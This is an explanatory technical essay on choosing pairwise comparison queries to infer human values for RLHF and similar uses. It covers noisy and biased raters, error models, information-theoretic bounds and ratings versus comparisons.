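# Choosing comparison questions to learn human values from noisy and correlated raters

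## What a comparison reveals about a hidden value

Preference learning from comparisons is a way to find out what a person or a population values by showing two options at a time and asking which is better. Psychologists and market researchers collect such answers to gauge tastes, and AI developers collect them to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies from a language model. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices, then trains the language model further to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, and because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

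Human answers cost money and some are wrong, so it matters which pairs people see. The aim is to find the value parameter θ, the unknown number or list of numbers that describes the value. A comparison query shows two options and asks which one the rater prefers. A rater is a person who answers these queries, and an AI model in the same role is an AI judge. A method is adaptive if it chooses each query based on the answers so far.

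### One value on one scale

Take the question of how bluntly a medical adviser should deliver bad news. Let θ lie between 0 (always soften it) and 1 (always state it bluntly). A rater reads two replies to the same patient, containing the same facts, one with bluntness x1 = 0.2 and the other with x2 = 0.6, and prefers whichever lies nearer to θ. The rater never has to put a number on anything. The arithmetic happens afterwards. If the rater picks the softer reply, then

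(θ − x1)² < (θ − x2)²

and, since x1 is the smaller of the two, this simplifies to

θ < (x1 + x2) / 2.

The right-hand side is the midpoint of the pair, here 0.4. So a rater who picks the softer reply has θ below 0.4, and one who picks the blunter reply has θ above it. The choice doesn't show how far θ is from 0.4. Raters with θ = 0 and θ = 0.39 both pick the reply at 0.2, and a rater who thinks even 0.6 is far too gentle still picks it over 0.2.

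The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the rule that people prefer the nearer option, which is called the ideal point model. *PAL* (2024), a framework for training AI systems on the preferences of people who differ, uses this model. Most work in the field assumes only that each option has a score and that the option with the higher score tends to win. With several values, θ becomes a point in a space, and the midpoint becomes a flat boundary halfway between the two options. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) describes each query as a question about which side of the boundary θ lies on.

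The example works only if someone already knows where each reply sits on the scale, which Jamieson and Nowak explicitly assume. The replies must also differ only in bluntness. If the blunt reply is also shorter, a rater may prefer it mostly for its length.

For a rater who never errs, comparing 0.49 with 0.51 is the same question as comparing 0.2 with 0.8, because both pairs have their midpoint at 0.5. The midpoint determines the question, but the distance between the options affects how well real people can answer it. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that answers become unreliable when the options are almost identical and also when they are so unlike that the rater has no common ground for comparing them.

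### Ten questions or a thousand

Suppose the answers are free of error and the scale has 1,024 equal steps. The quickest search puts each midpoint in the middle of the remaining range. The search begins as follows for a rater whose θ is 0.62.

| Query | Replies | Midpoint | Choice | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.5 | blunter | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.75 | softer | 0.5 to 0.75 |
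| 3 | 0.425 and 0.825 | 0.625 | softer | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.3625 and 0.7625 | 0.5625 | blunter | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Each answer halves the number of steps still possible, from 1,024 to 512, then to 256, and after ten answers a single step is left. (Query 3 is a warning of trouble to come. Its midpoint is only 0.005 away from θ, so the two replies would strike this rater as about equally good, and a real answer would be close to a coin toss. The point on the scale where this happens is the indifference point, and halving heads straight for it.)

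Now suppose that all the questions must be chosen before anyone answers. A fixed list of ten midpoints does best when they are evenly spaced, which cuts the scale into eleven pieces. Variani, Lahouel and colleagues (2015) give the general result in *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization*. After n error-free answers, halving leaves a worst-case error of 1/2^(n+1), while a fixed list of such questions leaves 1/(2(n+1)). With n = 10, these errors are about 0.0005 and 0.045, so the fixed list's error is more than ninety times as large. To tell all 1,024 steps apart, the fixed list would need 1,023 questions.

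Variani and colleagues note that a fixed list of questions does as well as halving if it asks for the binary digits of θ. The first digit is 1 when θ is at least 0.5, which an ordinary comparison can test. The second digit is 1 when θ lies between 0.25 and 0.5 or between 0.75 and 1. Comparing two replies can't test this, because a pair has one midpoint and can only separate values below it from values above it. This restriction is why a fixed list of comparisons is so wasteful, and it helps explain why adaptive choice matters so much for comparisons.

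Picking pairs at random is no better. Jamieson and Nowak study how to learn a person's full ranking of a set of options. For example, 32 replies of known bluntness, spaced so that no two pairs share a midpoint, form 496 pairs, but only 497 rankings are consistent with the ideal point model. Nine questions are enough if each one halves the number of remaining rankings. If the pairs are chosen at random, their bound implies that even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking requires at least 248 of them. They compare the adaptive procedure to an eye exam, in which an optician finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, repeating some questions in case the patient makes a mistake.

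Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. At ten dollars an answer, the ten halving questions cost $100 and the fixed list of 1,023 costs over $10,000. Those totals cover one value on one scale and assume that raters make no mistakes. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. There is some evidence that selection also saves money in actual training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used estimates of uncertainty to decide which replies to send for annotation, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. However, they measured how well the resulting models performed, not how precisely a value was located, so the one-sixth figure does not apply to the bluntness scale.

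### Counting what remains unknown

When raters can be wrong, no answer completely rules out a value of θ, so the search has to track the probability of each value. With error-free answers, tracking the remaining range would be enough. The posterior is the set of these probabilities after the answers so far. For example, if θ can take four positions on a coarse scale, each might start with probability 0.25. If a rater who is right nine times in ten then reports that θ is in the lower half, the probability of each lower position rises to 0.45 and that of each upper position falls to 0.05. A later answer can still raise the probability of the upper half.

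Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i)

where p_i is the probability of position i. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one error-free answer to a question whose two answers were equally likely. Four equally likely positions have an entropy of 2 bits, and 1,024 of them have 10. A yes-or-no answer supplies one bit at most, so no method of questioning, however ingenious, can be sure of finding one position among 1,024 in fewer than ten questions.

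A query's information gain is the expected fall in entropy from asking it. In the example with four positions, the unreliable answer lowers the entropy from 2 bits to about 1.47, a gain of about 0.53 bits. An error-free answer would have gained one bit. Even error-free answers gain less on average when they are predictable. If the outcome is already 90 per cent certain, the average gain is only 0.47 bits, which is why halving aims for questions whose two answers are about equally likely.

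Prior knowledge reduces the number of questions needed. If the four positions have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy H is 1.75 bits. The best plan first asks whether θ is at the first position or above it, then separates the second from the rest, and so on, taking 1.75 questions on average. The average does not always equal the entropy. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) states that any method needs at least H yes-or-no questions on average, and Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, add that the best method never needs more than H + 1 on average.

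### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose that θ is 0.6 and that a hundred raters compare replies at 0.35 and 0.75. Since θ is above the midpoint, 0.55, the correct choice is the blunter reply. An error is independent if it doesn't make other answers more or less likely to be wrong, as when a rater gets distracted and clicks on the wrong reply. If each rater does this one time in five, about eighty of the hundred still choose correctly, and the majority is almost certain to be right.

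Shared bias shifts many raters' answers in the same direction. Lambert lists a liking for longer answers among the known biases of preference data, and softening bad news tends to take more words. Suppose that this liking moves every rater 0.1 towards the soft end, so that each answers as though θ were 0.5, and that nobody makes any other mistake. All hundred then choose the softer reply. The vote is unanimous but wrong, so the biased group looks better than the careless one if we judge by agreement alone. Adding another thousand raters with the same liking would only make the wrong result look more secure.

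The distinction between noise and bias also matters when deciding whether to replace people with AI judges, whose answers cost less than a cent each. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI-generated data the reverse. If that is right, buying more AI answers does not fix their main weakness, because more data reduces noise but not bias. This is only a rule of thumb, and people's preference for longer answers shows that human data is biased too.

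### Which θ?

Everything so far assumes that θ has a true value, so that an answer can be wrong about it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes "ground truth" as the true value of the concept that ratings are meant to measure, and adds that it may be unknown or contested, or may not exist as a single thing. The bluntness scale has at least three candidates for the true θ.

θ could be one rater's stable preference, the degree of bluntness that this person would favour again next week. It could be the centre of a population, say of all the patients of a hospital. Or it could be the answer that people would give if they were informed and attentive: if they knew what patients later wish they had heard, and had read both replies to the end.

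Consider three raters whose own preferences lie at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and a query with its midpoint at 0.5. The rater at 0.3 picks the softer reply. This answer is correct as a measure of that rater's preference but wrong as a measure of the population's centre, which is the median, 0.6. The median is the natural centre here because it is the point at which a majority switches from one reply to the other. Suppose this rater would move to 0.55 after talking to people who have lived through such a diagnosis. The answer is then also wrong as a measure of informed judgement, even though the rater was sincere and careful and would have repeated it. Whether the answer is an error therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure. Bias depends on this too. A liking for longer replies distorts the measure of informed judgement if it would fade on reflection, but if it would last, it is part of what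 the rater prefers.

Developers have made this choice differently, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares their published accounts. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened applicants by how well their ratings agreed with the researchers'. In effect, θ was the researchers' preference, and a rater who departed from it had made a mistake. Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year as InstructGPT, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne also describes a role in which raters represent the public and decide how the system should behave, much as a legislature would. Raters in that role aren't measuring anything, so the idea of an error rate hardly applies to their reasonable answers.

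Disagreement alone does not show whether raters made errors or hold different values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some raters labelled hateful and others merely offensive. Most pairs of raters who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, so inattentive misreading is an unlikely explanation, although the study does not claim to exclude every kind of noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI systems in mental health, even experts disagreed, because they worked from different frameworks and norms. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that treating all such differences as error discards real differences in values, but concedes that telling the two apart remains hard in practice.

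A rater may also have no preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people readily answered questions on which they held no opinion. A rater who has never thought about how to break bad news will still click on one of the two replies. If the choice would come out differently next week, the rater has no stable preference to measure, even if a bisection search returns 0.617. The other two targets might still exist, most plausibly informed judgement, but only if somebody gives the rater the relevant information before asking.

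Researchers have to decide whose values they want to learn before the first query, and this decision affects the wording. "Which reply would you want?" and "Which reply would most patients want?" have different correct answers for the same rater. Coyne finds that instructions in RLHF studies often don't specify whose values raters should apply. Raters told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply their own standard, the company's or the community's, and Coyne suggests that this mixture may partly explain why raters in these studies so often disagree.

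## Choosing a model of rater error

In the example with four positions, the rater was right nine times in ten. In a real search, someone has to supply that figure, which matters as much as the answers because it determines how far each answer moves the posterior. A model of rater error is a formula that gives the probability of each answer for any θ and any query.

### Constant errors, and errors near indifference

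The simplest model has one parameter, p. For every query, the rater gives the answer that θ implies with probability 1 − p and the other answer with probability p. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) uses this model with independent errors and allows questions to be repeated, so the majority answer is almost certainly right after enough repetitions. A constant p is plausible when mistakes have nothing to do with the replies, as when a finger slips. It is implausible in a search that halves the scale, because halving soon produces close calls, like the third query in the search for θ = 0.62.

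In the logistic model, errors depend on the distance between θ and the midpoint m of the pair:

P(blunter reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − m)))

The slope k measures how sharply the rater tells the two sides apart. When k = 10, the rater gives the expected answer about 88% of the time if the midpoint lies 0.2 from the rater's indifference point, but only about 55% of the time if it lies 0.02 away.

RLHF developers mostly know this formula as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the exponent is the difference between the scores of the two replies. The two versions agree if a reply's score falls with the square of its distance from θ, so that a reply at x scores −c(θ − x)². Subtracting one score from the other gives 2c(x2 − x1)(θ − m), so the slope is k = 2c(x2 − x1) and grows with the gap between the replies. With c = 12.5, replies at 0.3 and 0.7 have a slope of 10. Replies at 0.49 and 0.51 have the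 same midpoint but a slope of only 0.5. A rater whose θ is 0.2 above that midpoint would pick the blunter one 52% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing about θ from that pair.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone derived a similar curve in 1927 from a model of perception. He assumed that each option makes an impression that varies from moment to moment, with normally distributed variation, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. The probability of choosing the blunter reply is then Φ((θ − m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the spread of the variation. With s = 0.17, this curve stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve with slope 10.

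These formulas are plausible when raters read both replies and find close calls hard. It is less clear whether they hold when both replies are far from what the rater wants. *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback* (Lim and Auer, 2012) gives two other formulas, for people searching a collection for a target image. In the first, the odds depend on the difference between the two options' distances from the target, and in the second on the ratio of those distances. Suppose we tune both formulas, and the squared-distance one, so that a rater with θ = 0.6 picks 0.7 over 0.3 with probability 73%. A rater with θ = 0.9 then has to choose between replies at 0.1 and 0.3, both much too soft. The probability of picking 0.3 is 97% with squared distances, 73% with the difference and 57% with the ratio. So a midpoint far from θ guarantees an easy question only under some of the models.

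### Lapses, individual raters and errors that repeat

A rater who doesn't read the replies at all needs another term. If a share λ of answers are random clicks, the logistic model becomes

P(blunter reply) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−k(θ − m)))

and even the easiest question has an error rate of λ/2. (With a very steep slope, this is the constant-rate model again, with p = λ/2.) Lapses are likely in long sessions or when pay depends on the number of answers. The table compares how often a rater gives the expected answer under each model.

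| Distance from indifference point | Constant, p = 0.12 | Logistic, k = 10 | Normal, s = 0.17 | Logistic with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 88% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 94.4% |

The last row determines how much one stray click can affect the inference. If the midpoint is 0.5, a single answer shifts the odds between the hypotheses θ = 0 and θ = 1 by a factor of about 600 under the normal model, 148 under the logistic model and 17 once we allow for lapses. Without a lapse term, an early slip can take many good answers to undo.

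Attention also varies by degrees. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) writes the log-odds of an answer as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater gives the query, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first reply or the more confident one. When β is zero, the answer carries no information about Δ. Defaults shift the answers of attentive raters too. On the bluntness scale with slope 10, a constant default of 1 towards the softer reply makes a rater answer as though θ were 0.1 lower.

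Raters also differ. In 1979 Dawid and Skene gave each rater a separate table of error probabilities, with one row for each correct answer. With two possible answers, each table needs only two numbers. For example, a rater who dislikes harshness might pick the softer reply 95% of the time when it is correct, but the blunter one only 70% of the time when that is correct. This rater's vote for the blunter reply multiplies the odds that it is correct by 14 (0.70/0.05), while a vote for the softer reply multiplies the odds for that reply by only about 3 (0.95/0.30). The model suits a pool in which each rater answers many questions of similar difficulty. It has no slope, so hard questions make a rater look careless. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to include individual raters in the Bradley-Terry model. One gives each rater a probability of reporting the answer the model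 implies. The other gives each rater a separate slope, which is negative for someone who systematically answers backwards.

Modelling rater error in more detail does not always change the verdict. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that if an odd number of raters share one error rate p below one half, a simple majority gives the same verdict as the full Bayesian calculation exactly when the prior probability of each answer lies between p and 1 − p. This is because a majority of one vote contributes odds of (1 − p)/p, and only stronger prior odds can outweigh it. With p = 0.3, majority voting is therefore optimal unless one answer was already more than 70% likely. The section "Choosing whom to ask when raters differ in skill or in values" covers raters of unequal skill.

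In all of these models, asking again helps, but it does not remove a persistent error, which the same rater repeats whenever the same question comes up. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) gives the extreme form. A comparison is wrong with probability p, and every repetition returns the same answer. If p is 0.2, the majority of eleven independent answers is right about 99% of the time, while the majority of eleven persistent answers is right 80% of the time, the same as a single answer. A milder form adds to k(θ − m) an offset u that is specific to the rater and the question and stays the same on every repetition. Persistent errors are plausible whenever something in the material causes them, such as a medical term that the rater misunderstands. Errors on different pairs are independent in this model, so asking about two new replies with the same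 midpoint does help, unless they contain the same misunderstood term.

### Estimating the model

The easiest way to check a rater's error rate is to repeat questions. If the error rate is p, two independent answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so a rater who gives the same answer 82% of the time has an error rate of 0.1. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts compared Chinese paintings, and each expert saw 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between. Individual experts repeated their answers between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. With two possible answers and a constant error rate, p would be between about 0.035 and 0.12, but these figures are rough because the experts could also declare a tie.

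A rater can pass this test by repeating a mistake or by remembering the first answer. Waiting longer weakens memory, but after a month a different answer might be an error or a new θ. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) cites work in moral psychology in which people's judgments shifted over time, and notes that most preference surveys in AI don't check for this. A rater may also look unreliable merely because the questions were well placed. Under the logistic model with slope 10, two answers agree 79% of the time at a distance of 0.2 and about 50% at 0.02.

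Counting a rater's mistakes on questions with known answers gives a direct estimate of their error rate. Twelve mistakes in forty give an estimate of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.44. Estimating the slope as well requires questions that vary in difficulty. Xing analysed one such experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The quality gap ran from 0 to 3 steps, and the fitted slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step. At a gap of one step, the person with the lowest slope would be right about 61% of the time and the person with the highest about 94%, so a single slope for everyone would have described both poorly.

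Questions about bars have correct answers that the experimenter can measure, but few questions about values have known answers. Telling raters to click on the left-hand reply can detect lapses, and asking which reply is blunter can show whether they have read both, but neither check measures how often raters err when judging which reply is better. An answer key written by experts doesn't solve this problem, because expert and gold-standard labels are subject to the same human uncertainty, as Purificato and colleagues remark.

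Overlap between raters needs no answer key. If raters 1 and 2 err independently, and A12 is the share of questions on which they agree, then

2·A12 − 1 = (1 − 2p1)(1 − 2p2)

Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% fit error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but they fit 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 equally well, because three raters who are mostly wrong agree just as often as three who are mostly right. The methods that Purificato and colleagues cite exclude the second solution by assuming that raters are better than chance, individually or on average. Models with a separate slope for each rater have the same problem, since reversing the sign of every slope and every score leaves the predictions unchanged. If raters share mistakes, the resulting agreement also makes them look more accurate than they are. "Allowing for errors that raters share"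 discusses this problem.

Differences in values can also be mistaken for noise. If 70% of a group choose the blunter reply, perhaps everyone has a θ slightly above the midpoint and answers noisily, or perhaps 70% have a θ well above it and 30% well below. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise answers alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences in such a group, and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. Asking the same rater many questions with different midpoints would at least distinguish between the two explanations in this example.

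Using several midpoints also separates slope from distance. A 70% preference at one midpoint implies that k(θ − m) is about 0.85, which fits a slope of 10 and a distance of 0.085 or a slope of 2 and a distance of 0.42. But if one rater picks the blunter reply 88% of the time at a midpoint of 0.4 and 73% at 0.5, the log-odds are 2 and 1, so the slope is 10 and θ is 0.6. This works only if the slope is the same at both midpoints and there is no default. Xing proves that if attention and defaults can vary freely from query to query, no number of answers can separate them from value. The proof covers only answers, so other measurements may help. In the experiment with the bars, one choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and almost none about the size of the gap, whereas response time gave 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4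 seconds over the largest gaps. The experiment did not show that the same holds for preferences between texts, but annotation platforms usually record response times anyway.

### The cost of a wrong model

Suppose that seven of ten independent answers favour the blunter reply. With a constant error rate p, three answers on each side cancel, and the remaining four give odds of ((1 − p)/p)⁴ for the blunter reply. A developer who assumes p = 0.1 gets 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If the true rate is 0.3, the correct odds are about 30 to 1. Both results favour the blunter reply, but a developer who assumes 0.1 will rule out half the scale and move on, while one who assumes 0.3 may want more answers. Ten answers are too few to reveal the mistake, since a rater with p = 0.1 makes three or more errors in ten about 7% of the time. Assuming too high a p wastes money on questions that the answers have already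 settled. The section "Working out how many noisy answers are needed" gives the query counts.

Using the wrong kind of error model can be worse than using the wrong parameter value in the right one. Suppose a developer measures an error rate of 0.12 on questions at a distance of 0.2 from θ, then treats that rate as constant. When the search reaches questions at a distance of 0.02, ten answers split six to four. The odds that the majority is right are about 54 to 1 under the constant-rate model, but 1.5 to 1 under the logistic model.

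Most research on wrong rater models concerns demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and an algorithm infers the reward, the score that the person is trying to increase. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. With continuous actions, for any set of demonstrations there is a pattern of behaviour almost identical to the assumed model that makes the squared error exceed half the largest possible value. The proof distorts behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way. The paper also proves that the expected squared error is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed and true behaviour if the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently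 curved concave function of the reward parameters. The logistic model meets this condition on a bounded scale, but adding lapses can break it because the curve flattens out far from the midpoint.

Their experiments support the optimistic reading. In small grid worlds and a lunar landing game, reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the true one, including when the true one was a model fitted to the play of ten people. The mismatch was larger in simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), where an algorithm assumed that people choose with logistic-type noise when they in fact had other biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. Inference was far worse under this assumption than when the algorithm modelled the biases correctly. The two findings are consistent, because a bound proportional to the model's error is weak when that error is large.

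The evidence on comparisons is more mixed. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) kept a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed noise level while varying the true noise in synthetic data, and the results held up fairly well. This is to be expected in one dimension if the midpoints are balanced around θ and errors are symmetric, because a wrong slope then mostly distorts the stated confidence rather than the estimate. Being wrong about what raters respond to is much more dangerous. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two accounts of how people judge clips of behaviour. In one, they judge by the reward collected within the clip. In the other, they judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If people judge by collected reward without noise, then in some tasks no preference model can recover an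 equivalent reward from their answers.

Attention that varies between queries can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three replies, where A is truly better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C also 60%, and B to C 88%, because C's faults are easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. The majority is right about every pair, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match all three percentages. A's equal leads over B and C imply that B and C have the same score, while the 88% implies that B leads C by about five times as much as A leads either. The model that best fits all three results ranks B first. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make the scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

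Xing analyzed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from language models. The votes contained more cyclic disagreement than chance would produce under any single set of scores (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per vote before correction for sampling noise, and counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. One score per model therefore describes these votes slightly inaccurately, but the data don't establish why, since pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapse in attention.

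Testing a model on fresh answers may not catch the errors that matter. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding simulated noise to the stated preferences left test accuracy high but made the behaviour trained on the learned reward much worse. For two kinds of noise, accuracy was at least as high as with noise-free answers. A better check for the bluntness search is to collect a few answers at midpoints far from the current estimate and see whether the error rate there matches the model's prediction.

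### Ratings against comparisons

A developer could instead ask raters to score each reply from 1 to 5, but this introduces a different kind of error, because one person's 4 may be another's 3. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods with the same 15 experts, five for each type of painting, on the same 150 paintings. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts agreed more on the ranking when they made comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they gave ratings (0.697). All five experts judging a pair agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% of the same pairs when their ratings were converted into comparisons.

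*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found the same advantage in judgments of image captions, where comparisons were also faster. The study left out tied scores when it converted ratings into comparisons, which if anything should have made the ratings look better. However, both studies mainly measured agreement, which also rises when raters like the same irrelevant feature.

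Comparing the paintings took far more expert time than rating them. A single judgment took a similar time in either format, with medians of 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings and 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparisons. But 50 paintings of one type need 50 ratings, while the researchers chose 612 pairs, so the totals were about 7 expert-hours for ratings and 108 for comparisons. On average, one expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings together took about an hour and a half and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.910 with their own panel's. By that measure, ratings did better in less time, although Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produce higher agreement when both methods use the same number of judgments. Their comparisons also used a fixed list of pairs, a design that adaptive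 selection improves on.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, find that most published work favours comparisons, and argue for using both comparisons and ratings. They treat a rating as a comparison between the item and a common threshold, so one model can learn from both kinds of answer. In simulations where a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating and the best items mattered most, either method alone reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, while a mixture exceeded 0.9 at the largest budget. Almost any mixture worked if each method received at least a tenth of the budget. The simulated raters shared one threshold, which the painting experts clearly did not.

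In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026), who also rely on simulations, recommend starting with ratings to get a rough picture with little effort, and then using comparisons to separate the close contenders. For the bluntness scale, the equivalent would be to show a rater a few single replies, ask whether each is too soft or too blunt, and start the comparisons in the region where the verdict changes. The ratings only need to be good enough to find that region, so a rater's personal use of the scale does little harm if the later comparisons can still move outside the region.

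## Working out how many noisy answers are needed

On the bluntness scale with 1,024 equal steps, ten error-free answers are enough to find the step that contains θ. Real raters make mistakes, and the number of extra answers needed depends on how often they do. We assume for now that each answer is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that θ is equally likely to lie in any step.

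### The minimum for any method

Before an answer arrives, it is uncertain for two reasons. We don't know on which side of the midpoint θ lies, and we don't know whether the rater will err. Since there are only two possible answers, the total uncertainty is at most one bit. The part that comes from the rater would remain even if we knew θ. It is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p:

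H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

Only the remainder can be about θ, so the information gain from one answer is at most I(p) = 1 − H(p) bits. In the four-position example, where the rater was right nine times in ten, the gain of 0.53 bits equaled this maximum.

Finding one of n equally likely positions takes log₂ n bits. The maximum holds for every answer, whatever came before it, so no choice of queries can raise it. Any method therefore needs an average of at least

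log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

answers. For n = 1,024 this is about 19 answers at p = 0.1, 84 at p = 0.3 and 344 at p = 0.4. When p is close to 0.5, I(p) is roughly proportional to the square of 0.5 − p, the rater's edge over guessing. Halving the edge therefore quadruples the number of answers, as the step from 0.3 to 0.4 shows.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) derives the same limit by turning a search into a way of sending messages. Suppose Alice knows θ and wants to tell Bob, but their line flips each bit with probability p. Both run the same search. Alice sends the correct answer to each query, and Bob treats whatever arrives as a rater's answer. If the search needed fewer answers than the formula allows, the line would carry more than I(p) bits per use, which Claude Shannon's theorems on communication rule out. Gretta and Price also prove that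 a search on a long scale can rarely finish early by luck. If it succeeds with probability 1 − δ, it must use nearly the full number of answers with a probability close to 1 − δ.

### Paying for confidence

The capacity limit covers the cost of narrowing down the range, but making the final position trustworthy costs extra. Let δ be the acceptable probability that the final position is wrong. Gu and Xu, in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that for large n the best possible average number of answers approaches

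(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The factor 1 − δ accounts for searches that sometimes guess instead of asking questions. A search that may fail 1% of the time can guess at random in almost 1% of its runs without asking anything, which lowers the average number of answers needed. Gretta and Price's SillyBayesianScreeningSearch does this. At δ = 0.01 it saves less than one answer, which is too little to matter in practice.

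The confidence term comes from confirming that θ lies above the lower edge of the final position and below the upper one. At either edge, an answer moves the base-2 logarithm of the odds by log₂((1 − p)/p), towards the truth with probability 1 − p and away from it with probability p. The average movement towards the truth is therefore (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p), which is 0.49 at p = 0.3. Odds of 100 to 1 have a base-2 logarithm of 6.64, so each edge takes about 13.6 answers and both take about 27. Adding the 83 answers from the first term gives about 111.

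That total is no guarantee at n = 1,024. The theorem says that the formula becomes exact as n grows, not how close it is for a scale of this length. There is a firmer upper limit in a theorem that Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov published in 1974. As Gu and Xu report it, their algorithm needs on average at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / I(p)

answers when all positions are equally likely, or about 151 in this example. The capacity argument, adjusted for the permitted 1% of failures, gives a lower limit of about 83. The best average for this scale therefore lies somewhere between 83 and 151.

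These figures are averages over searches that stop once they reach the required confidence. A developer who must buy a fixed number of answers in advance needs some margin above them. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the exact minimum number of answers in that fixed case as an open problem.

### Repeating each question

A simpler plan is to run the ten halving questions as before, but to ask each one m times and follow the majority. If each majority is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, all ten are right at least 99% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, says that the majority is wrong with probability at most

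e^(−2m(0.5 − p)²).

At p = 0.3, this bound falls below 0.1% at m = 87, or 870 answers in total. But the bound overestimates the error. Adding up the binomial probabilities directly shows that the majority is wrong 0.113% of the time with 53 repeats and 0.093% with 55, so 55 repeats, or 550 answers, are enough.

Stopping early reduces the number of answers further. A majority vote of 55 is settled as soon as one reply has 28 votes, which takes about 40 answers on average, or 400 for the ten questions. Gu and Xu analyse a better rule, which stops when one reply leads by a set number of votes. A lead of nine takes about 22.5 answers per question on average, or 225 in total. A lead of eight would take 200, but the search would fail 1.1% of the time, just missing the target.

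Even 225 answers is about one and a half times Burnashev and Zigangirov's upper limit. Repeating a question wastes answers because, at p = 0.3, 55 answers can carry up to 6.5 bits, but a halving question can yield at most one. Once one reply leads by four votes, the odds in its favour are about 30 to 1, and the next answer to the same question gains only 0.015 bits on average. An answer to a new question that splits the remaining probability in half would gain 0.119 bits, about eight times as much.

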